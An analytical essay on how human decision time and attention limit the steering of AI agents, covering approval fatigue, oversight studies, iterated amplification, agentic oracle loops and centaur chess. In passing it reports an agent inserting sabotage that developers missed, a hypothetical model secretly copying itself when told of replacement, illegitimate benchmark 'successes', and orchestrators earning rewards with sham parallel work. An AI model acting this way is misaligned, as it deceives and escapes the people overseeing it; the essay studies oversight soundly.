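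The person's time matters much less when each round also includes a long wait, w, for something outside the computer, such as an experiment, a delivery or a software test. The chain then takes n × (m + h + w), and the person lengthens it by a fraction h/(m + w). If a biologist has to grow cells for three days before she can ask the oracle about the result, spending an hour on each question adds only 1.4%. Ten rounds take about a month, and she adds ten hours. She can also do much of her thinking while the cells grow, and that part adds no time.

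She stays within 10% of the scaffold's time on the same chain only if her latency is less than a tenth of all the other time in a round. That gives her half a second when the model answers in 5 seconds, 4.5 minutes when it takes 45 minutes, and about seven hours when she has to wait three days for an experiment. Half a second is too short for almost any decision, but seven hours is long enough for her to sleep before deciding. A project's limit can also change during the work, because a simulation good enough to replace the experiment would remove most of w and make the person's hour the slowest part of the round.

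### One person and many lines of work

Time and attention are different quantities. Waiting 45 minutes for an answer takes 45 minutes of the project's time but hardly any of a person's attention, so she can direct something else while she waits. Fan-out is the number of separate lines of AI work she can direct at once without delaying any of them.

The usual formula for fan-out comes from robotics. In a 2003 paper, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, described a simple robot that takes a compass direction from its user, drives until it meets a tree or a rock, and stops there until it gets another direction. While it drives, the user can attend to other robots. The number of robots she can keep moving is

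fan-out = (time a robot can run unattended + time it needs from the person) / time it needs from the person.

Someone who has to steer a robot continuously can manage only one, because it can't run unattended. An oracle can run unattended for as long as the model takes to answer. If a person gives each round 60 seconds of attention, 5-second answers allow a fan-out (the number of lines she can direct at once) of 65/60, or about 1.1. Answers that take 45 seconds allow 1.75, which is still not enough for two lines without some waiting. With 45-minute answers, she can in theory direct 46 lines, or 10 if each answer needs 5 minutes of her attention.

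Fan-out increases the total number of rounds she can complete but does not shorten any single chain. With 46 lines of 45-minute answers, she can complete 920 rounds in a little over 15 hours, but each line has completed only 20, the same number as if she had directed it alone. That is excellent for 46 unrelated problems. If she has a single problem that needs a chain of 920 rounds, the other 45 lines can help only by trying rival ideas that she would otherwise have tried later.

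### Why actual fan-out is lower

The formula gives an upper limit, and people usually fall well short of it. When several answers arrive at once, all but one must wait. Olsen and Goodrich also explain that each line needs more attention as the number of lines grows. They divide this attention into four parts: choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and expressing the plan as an instruction.

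The time spent planning depends mostly on the problem, but choosing a robot takes longer when there are more of them. A program could make the choice, which Olsen and Goodrich compare to choosing which camera a security guard sees. If the system shows each camera in turn, the guard may miss a quick burglary. If it shows whichever camera detects the most movement, he will mostly see waving trees on a windy night. Similarly, the agent that seems to need the most help may be one the person should abandon.

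Some researchers think that understanding the situation is probably the biggest obstacle to a high fan-out (many robots per operator), however capable the robots become. When a person switches to another line, she has to recall what it was for, what has happened since and what she was worried about. People also have little ability to work on several lines at once. Markus Meister told Scientific American that it is a deep mystery why the brain can't run a thousand thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits per second. She therefore has to take the 46 lines one at a time and recall the details of each whenever she returns to it.

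Fan-out also depends on how long the user thinks a robot can run by itself, which *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes from how long it really can. Someone who checks a model every 10 minutes when it could safely work for 45 has a fan-out of 11 models instead of 46, if each check takes a minute. In the paper's tests against people's performance, the two most common fan-out formulas both gave figures that were too high. The gap between potential and actual fan-out grew as users' estimates became less accurate.

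Eight of the 14 developers Long and colleagues interviewed usually worked with three coding sessions at once. The most any of them had tried in ordinary use was eight, though one also described handing out small, isolated tasks to 20 sessions in the cloud. By the formula, a fan-out of three means that a session can run unattended for twice as long as the person must spend on it. When one developer returned to the first session, they could not remember what they had told it. Another found that reconciling sessions with overlapping work took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have.

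The same team then built a tool for planning and tracking parallel sessions, and tested it on 16 other developers at the company. Each had 20 minutes to complete six programming tasks with the tool, and 20 minutes for six similar tasks without it. With the tool, the average peak number of agents running at once rose from 2.31 to 3.25, and developers completed 63% more tasks per minute. So part of the limit comes from poor interfaces, and better ones can raise it. But the developers did not feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting the agents. The tasks were also short, and nobody had to review or merge the finished code, which would have taken more attention. The study therefore shows that people can keep more agents busy, but offers little evidence that they can steer more agents well.

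### What repetition does to judgement

Someone who makes the same kind of decision hundreds of times may stop paying attention, although the discussion so far has assumed that every decision is equally good. The clearest recent evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask users for permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they are approving, and reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests. In August 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

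Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. While each tester worked on a coding task in a test environment, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automatic check by another AI model blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

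These results probably make people look somewhat worse than they are. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing human approval with the automatic check. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who click through requests quickly may be more likely to reach 50 of them, so fatigue may explain only part of the decline. Still, even the early figure of 17% is very low for commands that were supposed to be obviously dangerous.

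Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage that a coding agent had put into their program. Even when a monitoring system displayed an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code.

The same Anthropic data are more encouraging about plans than about single commands, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. They may simply dislike more of the plans, but they probably also read them more carefully, because plans arrive less often and concern something they care about. Steering is more like reviewing a plan than approving a command, because the person has to think of the next question herself. But she can still type "continue" after every answer with almost no thought, and a tired person with ten lines open might well do so.

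If her attention lapses in this way, she does much less to make the chain reliable. In the earlier example of a 50-answer proof, catching half of the mistakes raised the chance of a fully correct chain from 36% to 61%. If she caught only 13.6% of them, as the testers did, the chance would be about 42%, and if she caught 5%, it would be 38%. Mistakes in a proof are different from dangerous commands, and a mathematician who cares about her theorem should do much better than a paid tester. But the calculation shows that someone could easily spend 18 hours on the proof and leave it almost as unreliable as it would have been without her. She might do more good by examining five important answers thoroughly than by glancing at all 50.

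### When an instruction is worth the wait

Pausing for time h to let a person decide saves time overall if the decision shortens the rest of the chain by more than h/m rounds, where m is the time per answer. With a 60-second pause and 5-second answers, each instruction has to save more than 12 rounds. With 45-second answers it has to save at least two, and with 45-minute answers almost any saving is enough.

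Over the whole chain, someone who steers every round finishes before the scaffold only if she needs fewer than m/(m + h) times as many rounds. This limit is one-thirteenth with 5-second answers, 43% with 45-second answers and 98% with 45-minute answers. A person with good judgement can easily meet even the strictest limit. With 5-second answers, if the mathematician needs four rounds and the scaffold needs four thousand, she takes less than five minutes and the scaffold takes five and a half hours. She would still finish first if she thought for an hour before each question.

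Hardly anyone has measured how much work a single human instruction saves. *From Tasks to Turns* (Wang, Su and colleagues, October 2026) came close, using records of 85 sessions of real users working with AI on code and writing tasks. For each instruction, the researchers restored the session to two checkpoints, one before the user gave the instruction and one after the AI had acted on it. An AI agent then finished the task by itself from each checkpoint, with the same model and budget both times. The researchers compared the quality of the two results and the number of tokens the agent used.

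In 409 of the 506 valid comparisons (81%), the two results were equally good. The result from the later checkpoint was better in 49 cases and worse in 48. Among the 409 ties, the agent needed over 20% fewer tokens from the later checkpoint in 112 cases and over 20% more in 128. In the other 169, the difference was 20% or less.

The study's design can't show that most human instructions achieve nothing. Between the two checkpoints, the user gave an instruction, the AI did some work, and the AI received new information, such as test results. Any of these could have changed how much work was left. To isolate the effect of the instruction, the researchers would have to start from the same checkpoint many times, giving the instruction in some runs and leaving it out of others. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons do not measure the causal effect of individual instructions.

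The measurements have other problems. A run can use fewer tokens after the later checkpoint without the whole task using fewer, because the work between the checkpoints also uses tokens. The count also includes text the model reads, so it can rise without more work being done, since a later checkpoint has a longer conversation to reread. Two results with equal scores can differ in quality, especially when the only possible scores are pass and fail. When the researchers repeated runs from the same checkpoint, 90% of pairs differed by a factor of about three or less, so a 20% difference in any one comparison could easily be luck.

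Wang and colleagues also compared whole sessions in which a second AI model simulated the user. On code-repair tasks, an agent working alone used an average of 16,770 tokens. With a simulated user it used 19,530, and the simulated user needed another 14,630 to write the guidance, so the total roughly doubled. The style of guidance made more difference on harder tasks that involved operating a computer by text commands. Agents completed 81% of these tasks with a simulated expert and 71% with a simulated ordinary user, and total token use was 4% lower with the expert. Real experts may not behave like the simulated ones, but the comparison is consistent with the view that time spent guiding an agent can be well used or wasted, depending on the guidance.

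## Handing the questioning to a program or a copy of the person

Good guidance can save more time than it takes, but a person who has to give it a thousand times will still need many hours, and may be paying little attention by the end. She can give it less often in four main ways: letting each step run longer, having a program ask the routine follow-up questions, training a model to imitate her questioning, or setting the problem and checking only the result. The table compares these for a search of 1,000 rounds.

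| Arrangement | Human decisions | Who chooses the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Steering every round | 1,000 | The person |
| Steps of 10 to 100 rounds each | 100 to 10 | The person between steps, the model within them |
| A program that passes on one round in 20 | 50 | Mostly the model, within rules a person wrote |
| A model that imitates the person | 1, after thousands during training | The imitation |
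| Checking only the result | 2 | The model |

### Longer steps

Users of coding agents already delegate many actions with a single prompt. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code. On average, each prompt set off about ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and some set off more than 100. At the average rate, if each action counts as a round, a search of 1,000 rounds needs about 100 human prompts.

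People mostly kept the larger decisions. A model that read the transcripts credited users with about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each prompt led to about 12 actions in sessions where the user was rated an expert, and five where the user was rated a novice. Novice sessions succeeded with firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. Models judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so users may have looked more expert when their sessions went smoothly. Still, the result fits the view that a few well-informed decisions can direct a lot of work.

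As users gain experience, they also seem to switch from approving each action to watching for trouble. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, while very experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

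The agent can also stop and ask. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches, where a human decision is likely to matter most. This helps only when the model treats the choice as open. If it confidently makes a wrong assumption in the third round of a hundred, it has no reason to stop, and the person may see only the finished work that depends on it.

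### Programs that ask the next question

A scaffold also produces the long turns of a coding agent. The best-known early scaffold was AutoGPT, an open-source program released in March 2023. The user entered goals, and the program repeatedly asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for a plan and a next command, carried out the command, and fed the result back. Users approved each command unless they turned that step off. AutoGPT attracted enormous interest, but it often repeated the same steps without finishing the task.

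The basic loop has hardly changed. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper on robots, gives a loop of a few lines, the same one used in coding agents. The program gathers the relevant text, the model reads it and names an action, and the program performs the action and records what happened. The task ends when a reply names no action. Most of the improvement since AutoGPT has probably come from better models.

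Some scaffolds do much more. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a system for long research questions, a coordinating model can take up to 1,200 turns on one question and give tasks to up to 16 other agents, each with up to 200 turns. An agent that finishes its task becomes a reviewer. The coordinating model can't send a report to the user until late in the process, when the program gives it the tool to do so. A person who would otherwise ask for a second opinion every time can write rules like these once.

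Suppose the program can handle 19 of every 20 rounds and passes the rest to the person, who then makes 50 decisions in 1,000 rounds. It is hard for the program to recognise which 50 to pass on. It can easily detect a crash, but a search that makes steady progress in an unpromising direction may look routine.

In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), for example, agents repeatedly changed the selection of data for training a model and tested the effect. With open instructions they raised the scores, but tended to settle into small changes to what they already had. The researchers then wrote stricter scaffolds. One required each attempt to start from a written observation and hypothesis, and another required the agent to adapt a method from earlier research. These scaffolds pushed the agents to explore, although the agents still chose which method to adapt. So a person can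 put some of her judgement into a scaffold in advance, but not her response to a result she didn't foresee.

### A model that imitates the questioner

She could let a model learn from her choices instead of writing rules. Iterated amplification is based on this idea, and *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested it on small problems. The method involves a person H, a model X that learns to answer questions, and a model H′ that learns to imitate H. Four processes run at the same time.

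1. H takes a question and asks X a subquestion that would help. She reads the answer, asks another, and after a fixed number of subquestions writes her own answer to the original question. The system records every decision.
2. H′ learns from these records to predict her subquestions and final answers.
3. H′ takes her place and answers many new questions, also with X's help.
4. X learns to give the resulting answers directly, without any subquestions.

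At first X answers at random, so H correctly answers only the questions she can answer alone. X learns those easy answers. H can then use them to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those answers too. If every answer depends on ten subquestions, then after three levels one answer from X depends on 1,000 of the simplest questions.

In one of the test problems, X gets a rule for shuffling up to 64 items and has to find where an item ends up after many repeats of the shuffle. To find its position after 20 shuffles, H asks where it is after ten, and then where an item in that position goes after ten more. She only has to know how to halve the problem, not work through 20 shuffles herself.

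The

 method is meant to preserve her judgement because the standard for good answers exists only in how she divides questions and combines the replies. Nobody writes down a separate score. Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a city's public transport, which requires weighing cost against convenience and the effect on the landscape. H′ learns to make such trade-offs from the ones H made. The system also has to keep consulting her, because X keeps changing and its new answers may need different follow-ups.

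The method worked on all five test problems. X learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computing per question. Learning to imitate H took between 6,000 and 24,000 queries per problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct examples. A person who would otherwise make 1,000 decisions in each search would save 24,000 decisions over 24 searches, enough to offset even the largest number of queries.

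That comparison is optimistic, because Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more queries. The experiment also used a simple program as H, so it gives no evidence about whether people can divide real problems this way. The poor results of Ought's programming relay are a weak reason to doubt that they can.

Several kinds of error could also go unnoticed. H′ copies H's blind spots along with her judgement, and may guess badly when X gives an answer unlike any she has dealt with. X then learns from those guesses. The finished X doesn't keep her subquestions and will generally reach its answers by a different route, so she can't inspect the steps as she could when she was steering. If X answers without writing out its reasoning, its fixed number of layers limits how many successive steps it can reproduce. It might instead learn a shortcut that works on the training questions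 but fails on longer ones.

The person's role may shrink further. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) mentions that systems may also be trained to find good subquestions, and Christiano and colleagues suggest that a very sophisticated model X might take over this task. The link to the person's judgement would then depend on each generation of models preserving that judgement.

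### Checking only the result

In the fourth arrangement, she decides only at the start and at the end, and nothing tries to reproduce her questioning in between. This works well when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Machine-checked proofs are the best case. If a reliable proof-checking program accepts the final proof, mistakes in the thousand rounds before it do not matter. She still has to read the statement of the theorem, because the machine may have correctly proved something other than what she wanted.

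Most checks are weaker than that. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, scores agents on long software tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, at least 16% of the runs scored as successes turned out on review to be illegitimate. A person who relied on the score alone would have accepted those runs.

Some results can't be checked quickly. She might have to wait years to judge an economic policy by its effects. Models also tend to have less training on such problems, because much of their recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Patel and Kourabi (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, observe that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, improved most in areas where answers can be verified. Checking only the result therefore works best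 on problems where autonomous search is already strong, and helps least on those where a person's judgement might be most useful.

### Whether an oracle in a loop is an agent

All of these arrangements gain speed by letting a machine choose the questions. Someone who wanted an oracle for safety could object that this abandons the oracle design, because an oracle in an automatic loop is already an agent. Jaan Tallinn raised an early version of this objection with his example of a "master" program that would query an oracle repeatedly in pursuit of a goal.

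*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that only estimates how likely an answer is to be true, and compares it to an oracle. The paper acknowledges that a user could turn this system into an agent, deliberately or not, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal and having a program carry out the answers. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) sets a lower threshold, counting an oracle as agentic if it breaks down a goal, generates its own intermediate questions and decides when to stop, even if it has no access to anything outside itself.

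Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the loop can do. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and affordances (available actions). A loop supplies a goal by carrying it from one round to the next, but it need not add any new actions. If it can only question the oracle and print a report, a person still decides what to do with the result, which was much of the original appeal of an oracle. But she no longer controls the search. Losing that control is serious if a strong search is dangerous in itself, because it may produce a report designed to manipulate her. With AutoGPT and Claude Code, she loses both protections, since these programs also carry out commands.

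Safety tests of the oracle may not apply to the loop either. In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) imagine a test that tells a model it will soon be replaced and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. Inside a scaffold, the same model might learn of its replacement from one email among messages about lunch and a fire-safety policy, and it could run commands rather than only answer yes or no. They argue that the test answer is unlikely to predict what the agent does, but concede that their evidence is preliminary and the question is open.

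### A thin loop and a heavy predictor

Defenders of the loop reply that a predictor with a simple program around it is easier to inspect than an agent that learned its goals through training. The goal is in plain text, the program is short, and every question and answer leaves a record. A person can change the goal or stop the program after any round.

This advantage is real but smaller than it sounds. The loop is easy to read because it does so little. Its most important line prompts the model for the next action, and reading that line doesn't reveal why the model chooses one action over another. The record is more informative, but studying all of it would use up the time the loop saved.

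In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares a language model to a forklift, which lets a weak driver lift more than a champion weightlifter. Nearly all of their combined strength comes from the machine. Similarly, he thinks most of the intelligence in an AI agent comes from a static model that learned to predict text and is not itself an agent. He estimates that this training used 99.9% of the computing that went into a system such as GPT-3.5, and that a light "adapter" used the rest. He argues that a model can train for trillions of steps on stored text, but not if it has to act and wait for a reward each time.

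Barak was partly answering *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which bases its case for agents on the claim that all problems are reinforcement-learning problems. He does not deny that agents are useful or that people will build them, or argue that a person must always be in the loop. He does expect the balance of power to change. If many agents can draw on the same forklift, a world of competing agents becomes more likely than one dominant agent, though he adds that such a world might not be safer.

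His figure has not held up as a general rule. In mid-2025, Patel and Kourabi wrote that companies still generally spent little on reinforcement learning compared with predictive training. In February 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* announced a coding model whose later training, mostly reinforcement learning, used more computing than the original training of its base model. The research firm SemiAnalysis attributes 18 months of progress at OpenAI entirely to later training, since o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the same base model.

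The broader claim may still hold, because a training stage's share of the computing doesn't measure how much it contributes to a model's intelligence. The title of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* suggests that reinforcement learning may get much less out of the same amount of computing. Rush adds in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor's next model did better in reinforcement learning when its predictive training had gone better. Predictive training still seems to contribute much of the intelligence.

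### When the loop learns what to ask

Both replies become harder to defend when the loop learns to choose questions. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes the Conductor, a small model trained to direct seven others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each problem, the Conductor writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step names a model, gives it an instruction in ordinary English, and lists which earlier answers it may see. For one programming problem, the Conductor asked one model to find an efficient method and another to turn that method into code.

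The training used only 960 problems. A plan earned a reward of 1 if it led to the right final answer, 0.5 if it led to a wrong one, and 0 if the program could not read it. Early in training, the Conductor wrote instructions that were sensible but included no checks. By the end, it had learned to assign planning to some models and verification to others. Across seven sets of test problems, it averaged 77.3%, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5, the best of the models it directed.

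The result supports Barak on where the ability comes from. The Conductor has 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network, and is much smaller than the models it directs. It added 2.5 percentage points to the best score any of them reached alone. But it also exposes a gap in his argument. The amount of computing each part does is weak evidence of which part sets the direction, just as a forklift driver supplies almost none of the strength but still decides where the load goes.

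The argument about inspection still partly holds. Anyone can read the Conductor's instructions, and five steps are few enough to read closely. But the reasons for choosing them now lie in a network trained to earn rewards, rather than in a few lines of code, and that training included no human judgement about which questions were worth asking.

The basic Conductor also falls short of a full search, because it writes the whole plan before seeing any answers. Nielsen and colleagues trained a second version that reads the result of its first plan and can then write another, which is much closer to steering. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes a far larger questioner, the Kimi K2.5 system from the Chinese AI company Moonshot, which can direct up to 100 agents through 1,500 steps. Its training penalised handing out extra tasks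 that looked like parallel work but brought no real progress. A questioner that learns from rewards may find such ways of earning them unless someone thinks to rule them out.

Iterated amplification would train the questioner on a person's choices. That should preserve more of her sense of which directions are worthwhile, but it would also limit the questioner to questions she would think of asking. A questioner that learns from results can find better questions than hers, but also worse ones that happen to score well. She could try to catch the bad ones by reading each plan before it runs. At 20 words per instruction, a five-step plan takes her less than half a minute to read, but a 1,500-step plan takes over two hours.

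## Human-machine teams in chess

Chess has the longest record of competition between human-guided machines and machines playing on their own. Both have usually played under the same time limits, so the results show the value of a person's choices when the time spent making them counted against the team.

A chess engine is a program that examines positions and recommends moves. A centaur is a team of a person and an engine in which the person can ask the engine about any move and makes the final choices.

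Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. A year later, in León, Spain, he played six games against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov, with each player using a PC and given an hour per game. They drew 3–3. In a 2010 essay for The New York Review of Books, Kasparov recalled that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month before the match. The engines caught both players' tactical blunders, which cancelled Kasparov's advantage in calculation and left them to compete on strategy.

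The León games suggest that using an engine makes two players more evenly matched, but six games are too few to establish much. No engine played alone, so the match offers no evidence that a human partner makes an engine stronger.

### Two amateurs and three computers

Eight online "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008 provided a better test. Players call them the PAL/CSS events, after their sponsor, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi, and the German magazine that ran them, Computer-Schach und Spiele. Entrants could use any help they liked, including several engines, databases and grandmasters, or let an engine play by itself, as many did.

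The first event, in June 2005, was won by a team called ZackS, which some onlookers guessed was Kasparov. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified the winners as Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire rated 1685 and just under 1400. Some grandmasters in the event were rated about 1,000 points higher. Without computers, the amateurs could have expected to score about one point in 300 games against them. In the final, ZackS beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov 2.5–1.5, even though he also had computers and was working with a colleague rated above 2600.

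The winners described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They ran mainly two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8, on three ordinary PCs. For each move they usually picked three candidates or fewer, based on experience or on matching engine choices. They divided the analysis between them, and when one player found a strong continuation, they compared the engines' evaluations of it. In one win against Dobrov, almost every engine ranked the same quiet pawn move first. The players chose a queen move instead, because they thought it would force him to misplace his queen before he could advance in the centre.

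Kasparov concluded that "weak human + machine + better process" was superior to a strong computer alone, and even to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process. This is the best-known argument for centaurs, but the first tournament supports it less strongly than it seems to.

The final lasted only four games, and ZackS did not dominate later events. Under another name they shared third place in the fourth event, and they finished seventh of ten in the fifth final. They ranked 33rd of 118 on a July 2007 freestyle rating list. They were also much stronger in some openings than their ratings indicate. Stephen had tested the opening of that win in hundreds of online games, and had found its sharpest move in a correspondence game months earlier. Because they had done their slowest thinking before the game, they played that move with two more minutes on the clock than they started with.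 Each move added 15 seconds, and Dobrov had used about six minutes by then.

Anson Williams, a London engineer who led the team that won the seventh event, is better evidence for Kasparov's claim. According to The Chess Drum's *Anson Williams… King of Freestyle Chess*, neither he nor his teammates had chess ratings, yet he won 23 and lost one of his 51 games over four tournaments. That record is too consistent to be luck, but it could owe a lot to his computers and his team's large file of prepared openings, which one teammate had spent years developing.

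### Who was playing

The names on the winners' list conceal very different arrangements.

| Event | Winning name | Who or what was playing |
|---|---|---|
| June 2005 | ZackS | Two amateurs with three PCs |
| April 2006 | Zor_champ | The chess supercomputer Hydra, entered by a team in the United Arab Emirates |
| July 2006 | Rajlich | Vasik Rajlich, author of the engine Rybka, with two other titled players |
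| October 2006 | Xakru | Two Czech correspondence players with up to four computers |
| March 2007 | Flying Saucers | Dagh Nielsen, a Danish mathematician and club player, with Rybka |
| June 2007 | Rajlich | Vasik Rajlich and his wife Iweta, also a titled player |
| September 2007 | Ibermax | Anson Williams's team |
| 2008 | Ultima | Eros Riccio, an Italian correspondence champion |

Hydra's win in the second freestyle tournament complicates Kasparov's account, in which Hydra was no match for a strong player with a relatively weak laptop. In the same month as the first tournament, ChessBase (2005) reported that Hydra, with 32 processors examining 200 million moves a second, was leading Britain's top grandmaster 2.5–0.5 halfway through a match. Hydra won the second tournament ten months later. Rajlich came second with Rybka's help, and Rybka playing unassisted came third.

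The time limit may explain part of that result. The second event gave each player 45 minutes plus 5 seconds a move, or about 50 seconds a move in a 60-move game, and four of the eight finalists were engines playing alone. The correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel wrote in *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that the organisers would probably return to 60 minutes plus 15 seconds a move, or about 75 seconds a move in a game of that length, so that people could contribute more. The organisers did this, and people helped choose the moves of every later winner.

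This fits the idea that human latency, the time a person takes to respond, determines whether her judgement is useful. But the entrants and their engines also changed between events, so the result can't be attributed entirely to the extra 25 seconds.

People also made mistakes that an engine playing alone would not. In *Rajlich Team won the third Freestyle tournament*, Nickel (2006) describes a player who ruined an equal position by releasing his mouse on the wrong square. Another finalist, an International Master, repeatedly ran short of time in the fourth event. Nickel still thought that people's positional ideas, not faster hardware, had decided the third final.

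Nickel competed in these events himself and plainly wanted centaurs to do well, but his reports include evidence for and against them. In *The Freestyle Champion is Xakru, dammit!*, Nickel (2006) quotes Dagh Nielsen's estimate that engines alone made up 30% to 50% of the fourth event's preliminary field. Only two of them reached the ten-player final, which Nielsen took as a sign that centaurs were better at the highest level. If engines were half the field and no weaker than the other entrants, two or fewer would qualify about 5% of the time. If they were 30% of the field, the figure would be 38%, so the result may be very weak evidence that centaurs were better.

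Four entries shared third place in that final, and two of them ran Rybka automatically. One of those two would have tied for first if it had won its last game instead of losing it. Hydra's team finished last, although some spectators suspected that a substitute was playing under its name.

Both engine-only players who qualified for the fifth final started choosing moves themselves once they got there, and they finished fourth and last. Nickel (2007), in *Freestyle Chess*, took the change to choosing their own moves to mean that they did not trust an automatic engine against opponents who could prepare for it.

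The sixth event included a 32-processor machine called Mission Control, which ran Rybka without human choices. It won the qualifying tournament but came sixth in the final. Nickel (2007) reports in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that three centaur teams tied for second, but one of them intervened in only two of its nine games and let the engine play the rest. Even in the tournaments that people won, a team could place high without steering every move.

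### Measuring the moves and the skills

Tournament places depend partly on luck and pairings. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, compared the moves themselves in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013). His judge was Stockfish 4, an engine released five years after the last PAL/CSS event, and he used three measures:

- the percentage of moves that matched Stockfish's own choice;
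- the average error, which is how much worse the played moves were than Stockfish's choices, in units roughly equal to a pawn;
- the average error scaled to the position, because players make larger errors when one side is already ahead.

Regan compared 850 freestyle performances with 849 by engines in computer-only events from the same years. Freestyle performances took 42 of the top 50 places for matching moves, where about 25 would be expected if the two groups were equal. On the two error measures, they took slightly fewer than half of the top 50 places.

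The error measures are probably better indicators of strength, since a move can differ from Stockfish's choice and be just as good. A high matching score may partly reflect how the teams worked. If a team compares several engines and plays the move they agree on, another engine is more likely to choose that move too.

Other differences between the groups make the comparison hard to interpret. The engines with the lowest average error played in a series of matches called CEGT, where they had an average of three minutes per move for the first 40 moves. Freestyle players had much less time, so coming close to those engines was a good result. Regan's freestyle group also covered all the PAL/CSS tournaments, including the many entries in which an engine played alone. If people improved the other entries, mixing the two would hide some of the improvement. The study shows that freestyle chess was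 about as good as the best engine chess of its time, but it can't show how much the people added.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) studied which human skills mattered by following 112 players through ordinary games, centaur games and games in which engines played alone after people had chosen and adjusted them. In ordinary chess, a rating 183 points higher raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points. In centaur games, a higher rating did not help players win and only slightly reduced their risk of losing.

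Some people were still consistently better than others at centaur chess, with past results predicting later ones. This ability was unrelated to ordinary playing strength, or even negatively related to it, which supports Kasparov's emphasis on process over talent. But some of this apparent ability might come from better hardware, because the study measured the rating of each player's engine and not the speed of the computer running it.

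The study has a larger limitation as evidence about steering, because both sides in its centaur games had a person and an engine. If the less skilled people were making their engines worse, a skill that helps one centaur beat another might add nothing against an engine alone. Testing this would require each person's engine to play the same opponents with and without that person.

Engines eventually beat such teams. In the Ultimate Challenge, an online freestyle tournament in April and May 2017 with $20,000 in prizes, the engine Zor came first, and the best centaur, Thomas A. Anderson of Germany, came third. That May, Kasparov was still confident that a suitable operator with an engine could outperform the strongest computers. One tournament doesn't refute him, since third place is close to first and another tournament might have ended differently, but letting a person make the final decision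 was no longer a clear advantage.

In his forecast about human-computer teams, Karnofsky did not say how long they would stay ahead of computers working alone. In chess, teams were still winning 11 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, but an engine finished ahead of them 20 years after that match.

### Correspondence chess

The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows players to use engines. Players have days to choose a move, and a world championship final can last two years or more, so human latency hardly matters. If people fell behind in freestyle chess only because they were slow, they should have kept their advantage in correspondence chess.

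For a while, human players could improve on the engines' choices in correspondence chess. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), by Jon Edwards, winner of the 32nd world championship, describes how he used to win by researching more thoroughly than his opponents. In one game, the engines of the time and a standard book on the opening both favoured a line that left White a pawn ahead, but Edwards saw that Black could set up a blockade and draw. He chose a different rook move, which led to an endgame he judged to be winning, although the engines could not search far enough ahead to prove it.

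In 2017 Edwards beat the Russian correspondence champion with a bishop move he had prepared before the game. A first glance or a shallow engine search suggested that the move lost a piece. Edwards had the idea and confirmed it with a computer, an example of a person and an oracle doing together what neither was likely to do alone.

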